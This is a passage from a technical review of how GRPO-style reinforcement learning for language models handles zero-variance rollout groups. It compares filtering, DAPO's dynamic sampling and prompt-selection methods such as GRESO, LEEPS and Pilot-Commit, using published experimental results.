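The effect on other prompts can be large. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how best to allocate a fixed budget of rollouts. When they trained on problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the success rate on some of these problems fell to near zero by the end of training. When they trained only on problems that the base model had failed 128 times in a row, the model lost much of its ability to solve easier ones. Mixing in easier problems largely prevented this loss.

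To find out what zero-variance groups do, an experiment therefore has to change how the trainer treats them and leave the other groups alone.

### A toy task where deleting the groups did harm

In *Target Policy Optimization*, Jean Kaddour ran such an experiment on a small transformer trained from scratch. The model had to write eight binary tokens in reverse order and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. An untrained model succeeds once in 256 attempts, so most early groups contained no correct answer, even with 32 rollouts per prompt. The trainer made four passes over each batch. It computed the KL penalty ($\beta = 0.04$) against the policy that had sampled the batch, since there was no earlier model to serve as a reference.

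Kaddour compared ordinary GRPO with a version that set the whole loss to zero for every zero-variance group. Across 30 random seeds, this change raised the final error from 6.3% to 29.7%.

The explanation in the paper is that these groups pull the policy back towards the one that sampled the batch:

1. On the first pass, the policy still equals the sampling policy. The KL gradient is zero for every group, and zero-variance groups do nothing.
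2. The mixed groups move the shared parameters. This also changes the model's answers to the prompts whose groups had zero variance.
3. On later passes, the KL penalty on those prompts resists the change. Deleting the groups removes this brake from most of the batch.

Other results in the paper fit this account. In a similar setup with eight rollouts per prompt, dropping the KL penalty raised GRPO's error from 27.6% to 92.5%. The paper's own method, which reached an error of 0.05%, fits the policy to a target distribution over the sampled answers. For a zero-variance group, that target is the sampling policy, so it restrains changes to the policy as the KL penalty does.

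The account also implies that the benefit depends on the setup. If the trainer takes one gradient step per batch, the policy has not yet changed when the KL gradient is computed, so there is nothing to pull back. If the trainer splits a single pass into several smaller steps, the pull begins at the second step. Without a KL penalty, the loss on a zero-variance group is already zero on every pass, so setting it to zero changes nothing. A penalty towards a fixed reference model would act from the first pass, but it would resist everything the model has learned since training began, not only the latest batch's side effects.

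The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to other settings, because GRPO was erratic on this task. Its error was 4.3% with one pass per batch, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four, 3.3% with eight and 1.1% with sixteen. Going from four passes to two raised the error more than deleting the groups did. Kaddour reports the deletion test only at four passes. Repeating it with one pass would test the explanation directly, because if the explanation is right, deletion should then make no difference.

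### Agents whose reasoning stopped depending on the task

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about agents that act over several turns. They describe a failure they call template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends much on the task. They trace it to updates on prompts with little or no reward variance.

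Entropy within a prompt cannot reveal this failure. If $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The second part, $H(Z \mid X)$, is the variety among attempts at one prompt, and it can stay high throughout. The first part, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt that produced it. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues take each piece of reasoning in a batch and compute its probability under the model given each of the batch's prompts. They then count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, completely generic reasoning would match its own prompt 1.56% of the time by chance. Across their runs, the best variant of this measure had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

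Their proposed mechanism starts from a bound like the one above, in which the reward gradient on a prompt is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. They sorted prompts into six buckets by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The reward gradient grew with the variance, while the combined gradient of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stayed flat. These two terms therefore make up a larger share of the update on low-variance prompts, where the researchers argue they erase the differences between prompts.

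The remedy keeps the prompts with the highest reward variance until they account for 90% of the batch's total variance. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this raised the peak success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO and from 12.1% to 21.1% with GRPO. On three other tasks, GRPO gained 1.2 points on one, gained 2.2 on another and lost 3.0 on the third. Its average gain over the four tasks is 2.35 points, although the paper's table lists 3.7.

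In a more direct test on Sokoban, four runs each trained on one quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance:

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Peak success | Mutual-information measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4 to 5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 to 4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0.0 to 0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0 to 0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

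The model clearly learned less from low-variance prompts. Whether they also harmed it is harder to tell, because a peak success rate cannot fall below the starting point. In another comparison, training on the lower-variance half of the prompts reached 29% success, below the 44% from the upper half but above the 17% from an unfiltered run, which later collapsed. Mutual information and success are also only loosely related. When the trainer kept every prompt but used only each prompt's eight best and eight worst trajectories, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

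The entropy bonus is a more convincing explanation than the KL penalty. The run on the lower-variance half had an entropy of 5.31 at the step where its success peaked, compared with 1.47 for the upper half, as one would expect if the bonus had dominated. A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the same prompt, so it does not push the policy towards one template for all prompts. An appendix to the paper proves that a policy close enough to the reference model in KL divergence keeps nearly the same mutual information.

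Two further details limit what *RAGEN-2* shows about zero-variance groups in GRPO. First, its main experiments use PPO, whose value model produces non-zero advantages even when all rewards are equal, so errors in the value model could cause some of the harm. Second, most of its comparisons involve low variance rather than zero variance. Low variance causes a separate problem in GRPO, which enlarges small reward differences when it divides by the standard deviation. DAPO already discards groups with exactly zero variance, but adding the new filter to it improved results by 2.9 points on average. If DAPO's own filter was active in those runs, as the paper implies, this gain came from filtering out groups with small reward differences.

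The filter can also discard useful data. In one GRPO run on FrozenLake, a navigation task, the filter lowered success by 5.0 points. The lowest reward variance on any prompt was 0.22, so the run had no zero-variance groups to remove.

### Exact zeros and hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested groups with exactly zero variance. It collected 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either solved in all 512 rollouts or failed in all 512. It then trained the model on this set, called Zero-Variance MATH, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and a KL weight of 0.001. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems mainly keep the policy near the reference model and do not make it more capable.

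This is good evidence that the model learns nothing from the reward term here, but it shows little about how strong the KL penalty is in ordinary training. The reference model is usually the starting model, and in that case a run without reward gradients never moves away from it, so the penalty has no effect. In a normal batch, mixed groups keep moving the policy, and the penalty on the zero-variance groups pulls it back toward the reference model.

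Cheng and colleagues tested the more realistic case by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 problems per batch and 16 rollouts per problem. The base model solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones at most once in 16 attempts. At those rates, fewer than 1% of groups on the easy set would have zero variance at the start of training. On the hard set, a problem with a 1-in-16 success rate would produce an all-wrong group 36% of the time, and problems with lower success rates would do so more often.

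A KL penalty and an entropy bonus together gave the best reward on the easy set but made training unstable on the hard set. Removing the zero-variance groups from both terms reduced the instability, but entropy still rose sharply when the model sampled a rare correct answer. Dropping both terms for all groups gave the most stable training and a higher reward.

The partial improvement suggests that regularising zero-variance groups caused some of the instability. For the rest, Cheng and colleagues point to the entropy bonus combined with strong updates towards rare successes. They found that the bonus alone could make entropy and answer length explode on hard problems, whereas a KL penalty could delay or prevent the early instability.

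### When the groups are inert, stabilising or harmful

The effect depends mostly on which terms accompany the reward:

| Training setup | Effect of zero-variance groups |
|---|---|
| No KL penalty or entropy bonus | Inert on every pass, except that they can enlarge the divisor and shrink the step |
| KL penalty towards the sampling policy, one step per batch | Inert |
| KL penalty towards the sampling policy, several steps per batch | Stabilising on Kaddour's toy task, untested on large models |
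| KL penalty towards a fixed reference model | Restraining: they limit drift but also resist what the model has learned |
| Entropy bonus, mostly solvable problems | Rare at first, so they have little effect |
| Entropy bonus, mostly unsolved problems | Probably harmful, because they push towards randomness without any reward to oppose it |

The first row applies when there is no entropy bonus and $\beta = 0$, which is the default in Hugging Face's trainer. In that case, a zero-variance group mainly wastes the computation used to sample it.

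## Does discarding these groups and sampling replacements help?

A trainer can drop zero-variance groups in two ways. Filtering removes them and updates on the smaller batch. Dynamic sampling removes them and samples more prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. Filtering seems to change little about what the model learns. Dynamic sampling often gives a better model after the same number of gradient steps, but in published runs it has needed two to five times as many rollouts. In tests where both methods used about the same number of rollouts, dynamic sampling had no consistent advantage.

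### How DAPO fills a batch

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling in March 2025 to stop batches from losing their useful content. The share of prompts that the model always answered correctly kept growing during training. Fewer and fewer prompts in each batch contributed to the gradient, which made the gradient noisier. With dynamic sampling, one training step runs as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples 16 rollouts for each one from the current policy.
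2. The verifier scores every rollout.
3. The trainer discards each group with 0 or 16 correct answers and puts the mixed groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, the trainer draws more prompts and repeats the first three steps. The policy does not change in the meantime.
5. Once the buffer is full, the trainer computes the advantages and makes 16 gradient updates.

The test in step 3 depends only on how many answers are correct. *DAPO*'s reward also penalises overlong answers, so rewards can differ within an all-correct group, but the trainer still discards the group.

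If the model solves almost none of the problems, the sampling loop can run for a very long time, so training libraries limit it. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* draws three times as many prompts as the batch needs in each round and allows at most ten rounds. If the batch is still not full, training stops with an error. The library discards any mixed groups that don't fit in the batch, so drawing too many prompts at once wastes useful rollouts.

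*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, samples 12 times as many prompts as it needs in a single round and keeps as many mixed groups as will fit in the batch. If there are too few to fill the batch, it leaves the remaining places empty.

### What replacement buys and what it costs

Suppose a batch has $B$ prompts, a fraction $f$ of groups has zero variance, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of a mixed group. If the loss has no KL penalty or entropy bonus, plain GRPO averages over all $B$ groups but gets a gradient from only $(1-f)B$ of them. Its expected batch gradient is $(1-f)\,\bar g$. Dynamic sampling fills every place with a mixed group, so its expected gradient is $\bar g$, which is longer by the factor

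$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If a fraction $f$ of groups have zero variance, the trainer has to sample $B/(1-f)$ prompts on average to find $B$ mixed groups, so the number of rollouts grows by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. It doubles when half the groups have zero variance and grows fifty-fold when 98% do.

Replacement also makes the gradient less noisy relative to its length. If the gradients of single mixed groups scatter around $\bar g$ with standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ of them has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$. Dynamic sampling raises $n$ from about $(1-f)B$ to $B$, which multiplies the relative noise by $\sqrt{1-f}$. For a batch of 64 prompts with eight rollouts each and $f = 0.5$, the averages are:

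| Treatment | Rollouts sampled | Mixed groups | Expected gradient | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the zero-variance groups | 512 | 32 | $0.5\,\bar g$ | 1 |
| Filtering, dividing by the remaining groups | 512 | 32 | $\bar g$ | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 1,024 | 64 | $\bar g$ | 0.71 |
| Keep them and double the batch | 1,024 | 64 | $0.5\,\bar g$ | 0.71 |

The gradients from dynamic sampling and a doubled batch differ only in length, and Adam cancels most of a constant difference in length. Replacing zero-variance groups is therefore much like training with a larger batch. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) left the refilling out of their version of DAPO because its effect is "similar to having a larger batch size". Unlike a larger batch, dynamic sampling keeps the number of mixed groups constant as $f$ changes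 during training and avoids computing gradients for groups that contribute none.

Filtering also avoids computing updates on zero-variance groups, which may be its main benefit. In the experiments in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), plain GRPO spent 61% of its training time on updates. If half the groups have zero variance and the trainer processes them like the others, skipping them could shorten a step by up to about 30%.

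The result of comparing GRPO with dynamic sampling can depend on what is held equal. With equal gradient steps, dynamic sampling uses more rollouts, and with equal rollouts, it takes only $(1-f)$ times as many steps as GRPO. A comparison at equal wall-clock time usually falls between these two, depending on how the system generates text.

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training down much. In a system that waits for every rollout before it updates the policy, a few very long answers determine how long generation takes, and many processors sit idle while those answers finish. Extra prompts can use that idle time, though a system that generates continuously has little of it. This works best if the trainer starts the extra prompts with the others, since each additional round has to wait for its own longest answer.

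Le and colleagues found that sampling took about half the time of a GRPO step. If sampling time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, doubling the rollouts makes a step 1.5 times as long. The slowdown was larger in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), where DAPO steps took roughly three times as long as GRPO steps because of the discarded groups. The researchers therefore ran DAPO for about a third as many steps.

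### Results at equal numbers of steps

The best-known result comes from *DAPO* itself. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B, added one technique at a time, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + a higher upper clipping bound | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
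| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

The largest gain came with the last step, adding dynamic sampling, but the table is weak evidence for an effect of that size. It has a single score for each recipe, with no repeated runs, and eight percentage points on 30 problems is between two and three problems, although each score averages 32 attempts. Because dynamic sampling was added last, the table doesn't show how much it would have helped plain GRPO. It also doesn't include the number of rollouts. *DAPO* also reports beating an earlier DeepSeek model, which scored 47%, with half as many training steps. But a step with dynamic sampling needs more rollouts, so the computation was not necessarily halved.

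*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports a more careful comparison on a much smaller model. Qwen3-1.7B trained for 250 steps on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems, with eight prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt. Each method had two runs at its own best learning rate. On 500 held-out problems, accuracy rose from 37.5% before training to 40.2% with ordinary sampling and 42.5% with DAPO's dynamic sampling. To gain the extra 2.3 points, dynamic sampling used 137 rollouts per step instead of 64.

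Le and colleagues compared GRPO with dynamic sampling twice for each of two models, once with the same number of gradient steps and once with the same number of rollouts, or as close to it as possible. The last column averages their accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and training set | Run | Rollouts | Gradient steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH | GRPO | 172,032 | 672 | 31.1% |
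| | Dynamic sampling, equal steps | 421,888 | 672 | 32.9% |
| | Dynamic sampling, equal rollouts | 172,032 | 320 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k | GRPO | 540,672 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| | Dynamic sampling, equal steps | 2,859,008 | 1,056 | 49.6% |
| | Dynamic sampling, nearest to equal rollouts | 827,392 | 32 | 35.1% |

At equal steps, the smaller model gained 1.8 points for 2.45 times the rollouts. The larger one gained nothing for 5.29 times the rollouts.

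Dynamic sampling's poor result in the last row, 35.1%, mostly reflects how that run began. Only about 2% of the problems in a batch gave mixed groups at first, so each full batch took more than 400,000 rollouts. The trainer makes 16 gradient steps per batch, and the run ended after two batches, when the model had barely trained. If the longer run began in the same way, its first two batches used 29% of all its rollouts, and the other 64 needed about 3.9 times as many rollouts as GRPO. NVIDIA's example settings would have stopped such a run with an error, because ten rounds of 1,536 prompts would have produced only about 307 of the 512 mixed groups the batch needs.

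Another comparison found no benefit. In *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on the problems from *DAPO* and reported the best checkpoint of each run. Plain GRPO averaged 71.2% on four benchmarks, and GRPO with resampling averaged 70.6%. (The paper calls the second method zero-variance filtering, but it resamples until the batch is full.) Nearly all of the difference came from AIME problems, where plain GRPO scored 61.3% and GRPO with resampling scored 58.1%. A gap of 0.6 points between single best checkpoints is too small to show that resampling did harm. Because of this result, the researchers left resampling out of their experiments on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

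### Results at equal numbers of rollouts

If dynamic sampling works like a larger batch, it should be compared with plain GRPO on a batch of about the same total size. In Koyluoglu's experiments, plain GRPO at that size used 16 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 128 rollouts per step, and reached 41.4%, 1.1 points below dynamic sampling. The standard errors that the paper gives for its other comparisons imply an uncertainty of about 0.8 points for a single pair of settings, so the difference could easily be chance.

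Using the extra rollouts for more training steps worked less well than dynamic sampling. Ordinary sampling with eight prompts per batch averaged 40.5% accuracy between steps 600 and 1,000, by which point it had used more rollouts than dynamic sampling used in its whole run. With about half of the groups at zero variance, a batch of eight contains only about four mixed groups. Doubling that number probably matters more than it would in a batch of 512.

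Singh and colleagues got a less favourable result. In their tests on small Qwen3 models, dynamic sampling ended 1.8 points below plain GRPO (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.7 points). They fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons before running the experiments, and they gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, including the tokens in discarded groups.

The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Koyluoglu tuned it separately for each method, whereas Singh and colleagues used one default rate of $10^{-6}$. For the same number of tokens, dynamic sampling takes fewer steps, so it changes the model less unless each step is larger. The default rate was also too low for Qwen3-0.6B, where doubling it raised the accuracy of plain GRPO by 1.9 points, about as much as choosing prompts before sampling did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, doubling it lowered accuracy by about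 three points.

Less noisy gradients usually allow a higher learning rate. Koyluoglu tested a method that picks prompts likely to give mixed groups. In runs with eight prompts and eight rollouts, its best learning rate was eight times the best rate for ordinary sampling. Comparing the two methods at a single learning rate can therefore favour either one.

Increasing the share of mixed groups does not reliably improve learning. Singh and colleagues chose prompts in advance, which raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting at their default learning rate, but accuracy improved in only some of those settings. Across ten batch layouts, Koyluoglu found no correlation between the share of zero-variance groups that such a method removed and the resulting gain in accuracy ($r \approx 0.00$, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to +0.63). Ten layouts are too few to rule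 out a moderate relationship, but both results are evidence against judging a method by how many zero-variance groups it eliminates.

### ScaleRL and practice in large runs

Khatri and colleagues tested filtering at a much larger scale. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and produced a recipe called ScaleRL, which filters zero-variance groups and does not replace them. To compare recipes, they fitted a curve to the accuracy $R$ on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems as a function of the computation $C$:

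$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (C_{1/2}/C)^{b}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $R_\infty$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{1/2}$ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the recipe can make training more efficient, raise the ceiling, or both.

In the early experiments, on a model with 8 billion parameters and batches of 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, filtering raised the fitted ceiling. The researchers then added a rule called no-positive-resampling, which tracks the model's pass rate on each prompt and permanently removes any prompt that reaches 90%. This also raised the ceiling.

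The advantage of filtering largely disappeared in a longer test. Khatri and colleagues started from the complete recipe, undid one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The version that kept zero-variance groups in the batch reached about the same ceiling as the others, within the 0.02 margin they had estimated from three repeated runs. This is expected, since filtering changes only the divisor and Adam cancels most of that change. The reported results of the longer test don't include a run without no-positive-resampling, so the evidence for that rule comes from the early experiment.

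The study's results on batch size are more informative about dynamic sampling. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 rollouts raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but the computation needed to reach half of the gain rose from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours. If about 63% of groups had zero variance, replacing them would increase the number of mixed groups by the same factor, about 2.7. If this is equivalent to using a larger batch, dynamic sampling should look inefficient in short runs and improve results in long ones. Nobody has yet tested this prediction directly at that scale, and most comparisons at equal numbers of rollouts come from short runs on small models.

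Refilling the batch also caused delays in the system that Khatri and colleagues used for their version of DAPO. Each text-generating process had a fixed share of the prompts, so a process with many zero-variance groups had to keep sampling while the others waited. The team avoided this by sampling 80 prompts at the start instead of 48 and dropping the zero-variance groups. More than 48 groups remained, so fewer than 40% of the 80 had zero variance.

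Other large runs from 2025 also dropped these groups. According to Khatri and colleagues, ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking computed the loss only on prompts whose responses received different rewards, and MiniMax-M1 discarded zero-variance prompts. Both recipes are more than a year old, and newer models may use others. Dynamic sampling remains a standard option in training software, including NVIDIA's library.

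### Forgotten easy problems and neglected hard ones

DAPO drops a group from one update but leaves its prompt in the pool, so if the model starts to fail a problem it had mastered, later mixed groups can correct this. No-positive-resampling removes prompts permanently, so the trainer can't sample new groups from them to correct such a failure.

The rule also removes prompts that the policy could still learn from. With 16 rollouts, a pass rate of at least 90% means 15 or 16 correct answers. A prompt that the policy solves 80% of the time meets this threshold in 14% of groups, so a trainer that relied on a single group would remove some prompts by chance. A prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time would still produce a mixed group 81% of the time. Removing it makes sense only if other prompts are a better use of the rollouts.

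*ReNCE* (2026) filters prompts more strictly. It trains only on prompts for which at least half of the rollouts are wrong, and it permanently removes prompts for which more than 80% are correct. This gave better results than dropping only the zero-variance groups. However, *ReNCE* uses a different training objective from GRPO, so the best threshold may not carry over.

Models mostly seem to retain their ability on easy prompts that are removed from training. Khatri and colleagues adopted their rule because prompts that become easy tend to stay easy, and Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in tool calling. Koyluoglu counted the held-out problems that the untrained model had solved at least once in 16 attempts and the trained model never solved. Out of 500 problems, there were 26 after ordinary sampling and 28 after a curriculum that rarely used mastered prompts, a difference small enough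 to be due to chance. The main reason for concern is that Cheng and colleagues' model lost much of its ability on easier problems when it trained only on problems it had always failed. Removing easy prompts from a very hard training set could cause some of the same loss, so it makes sense to test the model on removed prompts from time to time.

DAPO's version of dynamic sampling neglects hard problems no more than plain GRPO does. The model learns nothing from an all-wrong group under plain GRPO either, and for a given number of rollouts both methods sample each hard prompt equally often. Because DAPO draws replacements from the whole pool, the expected gradient of every prompt grows by the same factor, so the balance between easy and hard prompts stays the same.

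Permanent removal is riskier for hard prompts than for easy ones. Koyluoglu describes MobileRL, a method for training agents that operate phones, which samples a task less often after two passes without any reward and removes it after three more. Koyluoglu also cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the distinct queries went from zero variance to differing rewards during training. Removing those queries early would have lost the training signal they later provided.

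Some methods resample the same prompt instead of replacing it. *GDEPO* (2026) resamples a prompt whose answers were all wrong until it gets a correct one or reaches a limit on attempts. Ellison and colleagues' dynamic sampling redraws any zero-variance prompt up to four times before dropping it for that step. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, the chance of getting a mixed group of eight is 34% in one draw and 87% within five. The prompt's weight in training therefore grows 2.6-fold, while a prompt the policy solves half the time gains almost nothing.

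Discarding these groups and sampling replacements helps the model reach rare correct answers, but it also worsens the bias described earlier, in which mixed groups overstate the success rate on hard prompts and training penalises wrong answers too strongly. If the policy never solves a problem, resampling uses more compute without helping.

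## Can wasted groups be avoided before they are fully sampled?

Dynamic sampling discards a zero-variance group only after generating all of its rollouts. Several newer methods predict which groups will have zero variance and skip them or stop sampling them early. In the most direct comparison, a method called LEEPS matched or beat dynamic sampling with a quarter to half as many rollouts. The reduction in rollouts is usually smaller relative to plain GRPO. Prediction is riskiest on hard problems, where a wrongly skipped group might have produced the model's first correct answer.

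### Why a list made before training goes stale

The simplest approach, testing the starting model on every prompt and dropping those it always or never solves, is unreliable because success rates change during training. Suppose the policy solves a problem 2% of the time at first, 50% midway through training and 98% at the end. With eight rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is 15%, then 99%, then 15% again. A list of prompts chosen before training would probably exclude this problem as too hard, and a list chosen midway would keep it long after the policy had mastered it.

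Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for not relying on a single filter before training. A useful predictor therefore needs recent evidence, which is usually scarce. The trainer may have only one group of eight rollouts for a prompt, sampled from a policy that has since changed.

### Skipping prompts by their record

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced GRESO in *Act Only When It Pays*. GRESO is a filter that can skip a prompt before sampling any rollouts. They found that prompts that give no learning signal in one epoch (a pass through the training set) are likely to give none in the next few, so GRESO uses each prompt's reward history to predict whether sampling it again is worthwhile.

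The skipping is partly random, so a prompt with a poor record still has some chance of returning. Suppose a problem has a fixed success rate of 2% and comes up once in each of ten epochs, with eight rollouts each time it is sampled. If the trainer always samples it, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 80%. If the trainer removes it after one all-wrong group, that chance falls to 15%. If the trainer instead halves the probability of sampling it after each all-wrong group, the chance is 40%, with about a third as many rollouts as always sampling it.

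*Act Only When It Pays* reports that GRESO shortens training without lowering accuracy on mathematical reasoning.

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues use a simpler rule that skips only prompts the model has mastered. The trainer counts how many epochs in a row a prompt has produced an all-correct group, and skips the prompt when the count reaches a limit of one or two. The paper describes the skip as temporary, but its formula selects each epoch's prompts from those used in the previous epoch, so a skipped prompt would never return.

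With this filter and a second technique, training reached comparable performance 1.7 times as fast as plain GRPO for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single-turn tasks, and 2.6 times as fast for Qwen3-4B on multi-turn tasks. The second technique generates all the rollouts but updates the policy only on the subset with the highest reward variance. It probably accounts for much of the gain, because updates took three to five times as much computation as sampling in these tasks. *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, which introduced the technique, reports that it alone made training at least 1.7 times as fast. Liu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling made training much slower, but they did not compare its final accuracy with their method's.

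### Stricter thresholds and permanent retirement

*ReNCE* also removes mastered prompts, but its rule is stricter and explicitly permanent. Its threshold is 80%, so with eight rollouts it removes a prompt once at least seven are correct. A problem the policy solves only 70% of the time would meet that condition in 26% of groups.

*ReNCE*'s other limit allows at most half of a prompt's rollouts to be correct. *ReNCE* applies this limit after sampling the whole group, so it saves no rollouts. It can increase the number of rollouts needed to fill a batch, because it rejects more than a third of the groups from a problem that the policy solves half the time. Any saving has to come from retiring prompts, and the paper does not measure that saving.

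On Qwen3-4B, *ReNCE* averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.8% for DAPO and 60.3% for GRPO. Dropping only the zero-variance groups, without the stricter limit, lowered the average for *ReNCE*'s own training objective to 58.9%. The limit made almost no difference to DAPO, which averaged 61.5% with it and 61.8% without it, so there is little reason to adopt it in GRPO-style training.

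The published retirement rule can also retire problems that the model fails. It counts a rollout as a success if it earns the highest reward in its group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and earn equal rewards, all eight count as successes, and the rule retires the problem as mastered. Counting only correct answers as successes would avoid this, though the released code may handle the case differently.

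### Using evidence from similar prompts

The trainer has no results for a prompt it has never sampled, and if a prompt's last group was all wrong, that result is weak evidence of its success rate. *LEEPS* addresses both cases by using results from similar prompts. Before training, it runs the model on each prompt and stores the internal activations at the last token. It estimates a prompt's success rate from up to 64 prompts that have similar activations and already have results, giving the most similar ones the most weight.

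At each step, the method draws 4,096 candidate prompts and selects 256 for sampling, from two pools:

- **Exploit:** prompts whose latest group was mixed. If the fraction correct was $\hat a$, the chance of selection is proportional to $\hat a(1-\hat a)$, which is highest at one half.
- **Explore:** new prompts and those whose latest group had zero variance. The trainer takes the prompts with the highest score

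$$w = \frac{1 - 2\,|\hat a_{\text{near}} - 0.5|}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

Here $\hat a_{\text{near}}$ is the estimate from the neighbours and $n$ is the number of times the trainer has already sampled the prompt. An estimate of 50% gives a new prompt a score of 1, which falls to 0.5 after three unsuccessful tries.

The method then sets each pool's share of the batch so that about 90% of the groups should be mixed. If 95% of recent groups from exploit prompts and 60% of those from explore prompts were mixed, about 14% of the batch would go to explore prompts.

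All runs used groups of eight and trained on DAPO-Math-17k. Dynamic sampling made the same number of policy updates as the other methods but needed more rollouts:

| Model | Method | Rollouts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 573,000 | 37.0% |
| | Dynamic sampling | 1,260,000 | 38.0% |
| | LEEPS | 573,000 | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 369,000 | 45.2% |
| | Dynamic sampling | 768,000 | 45.6% |
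| | LEEPS | 369,000 | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 328,000 | 22.6% |
| | Dynamic sampling | 1,231,000 | 24.2% |
| | LEEPS | 328,000 | 24.3% |

Total training time fell from 10.4 hours with dynamic sampling to 6.8 hours with LEEPS for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 16.4 to 12.1 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. Selecting prompts added only about two seconds per step.

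The saving in rollouts is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Each score comes from the best checkpoint, selected on the same benchmarks used for the comparison, and the paper reports no repeated runs. All methods also used the same learning rate, which can favour some over others, as Koyluoglu's experiments showed. Singh and colleagues had found that choosing prompts in advance improved accuracy in only some of their settings.

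Dynamic sampling looks less useful as a baseline when plain GRPO is run for longer. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO matched LEEPS's 39.2% after 520 steps, or about 1,065,000 rollouts, which is fewer than dynamic sampling used to reach 38.0%. LEEPS reached that 39.2% score in 270 steps, so its saving over plain GRPO was also close to half.

Using neighbours seems to matter, because when explore prompts were chosen at random instead, accuracy fell to 37.5% on the smaller model and 45.9% on the larger one. This removed most or all of the advantage over dynamic sampling.

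### Testing a prompt with a few rollouts

A trainer can also test a prompt with the current policy before giving it a full group. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, call their version of this idea Pilot-Commit. With a budget of 64 rollouts per prompt, a step works as follows:

1. The trainer draws 384 prompts and samples 16 pilot rollouts for each.
2. It keeps prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%.
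3. It samples 48 more rollouts for each of 128 kept prompts, and trains on all 64.
4. It saves any surplus prompts for up to four steps.
5. It permanently removes prompts whose pilot rollouts were all correct.

This takes 12,288 rollouts per step, compared with 8,192 for GRPO. The DAPO baseline takes 24,576 because it samples all 64 rollouts for all 384 prompts. The extra cost over GRPO pays off only if each update teaches the model more. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how many million rollouts each method needed to reach a target accuracy in mathematics:

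| Model | Rollouts per prompt | Target | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 128 | 44.0% | 10.57 | 15.97 | 42.02 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64 | 47.3% | 1.66 | 2.50 | not reached |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64 | 47.3% | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 64 | 57.0% | 2.15 | 4.10 | 4.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 41.3% | 1.93 | 1.97 | 4.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16 | 45.0% | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.69 |
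| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16 | 47.1% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16 | 54.3% | 0.51 | 0.52 | not reached |

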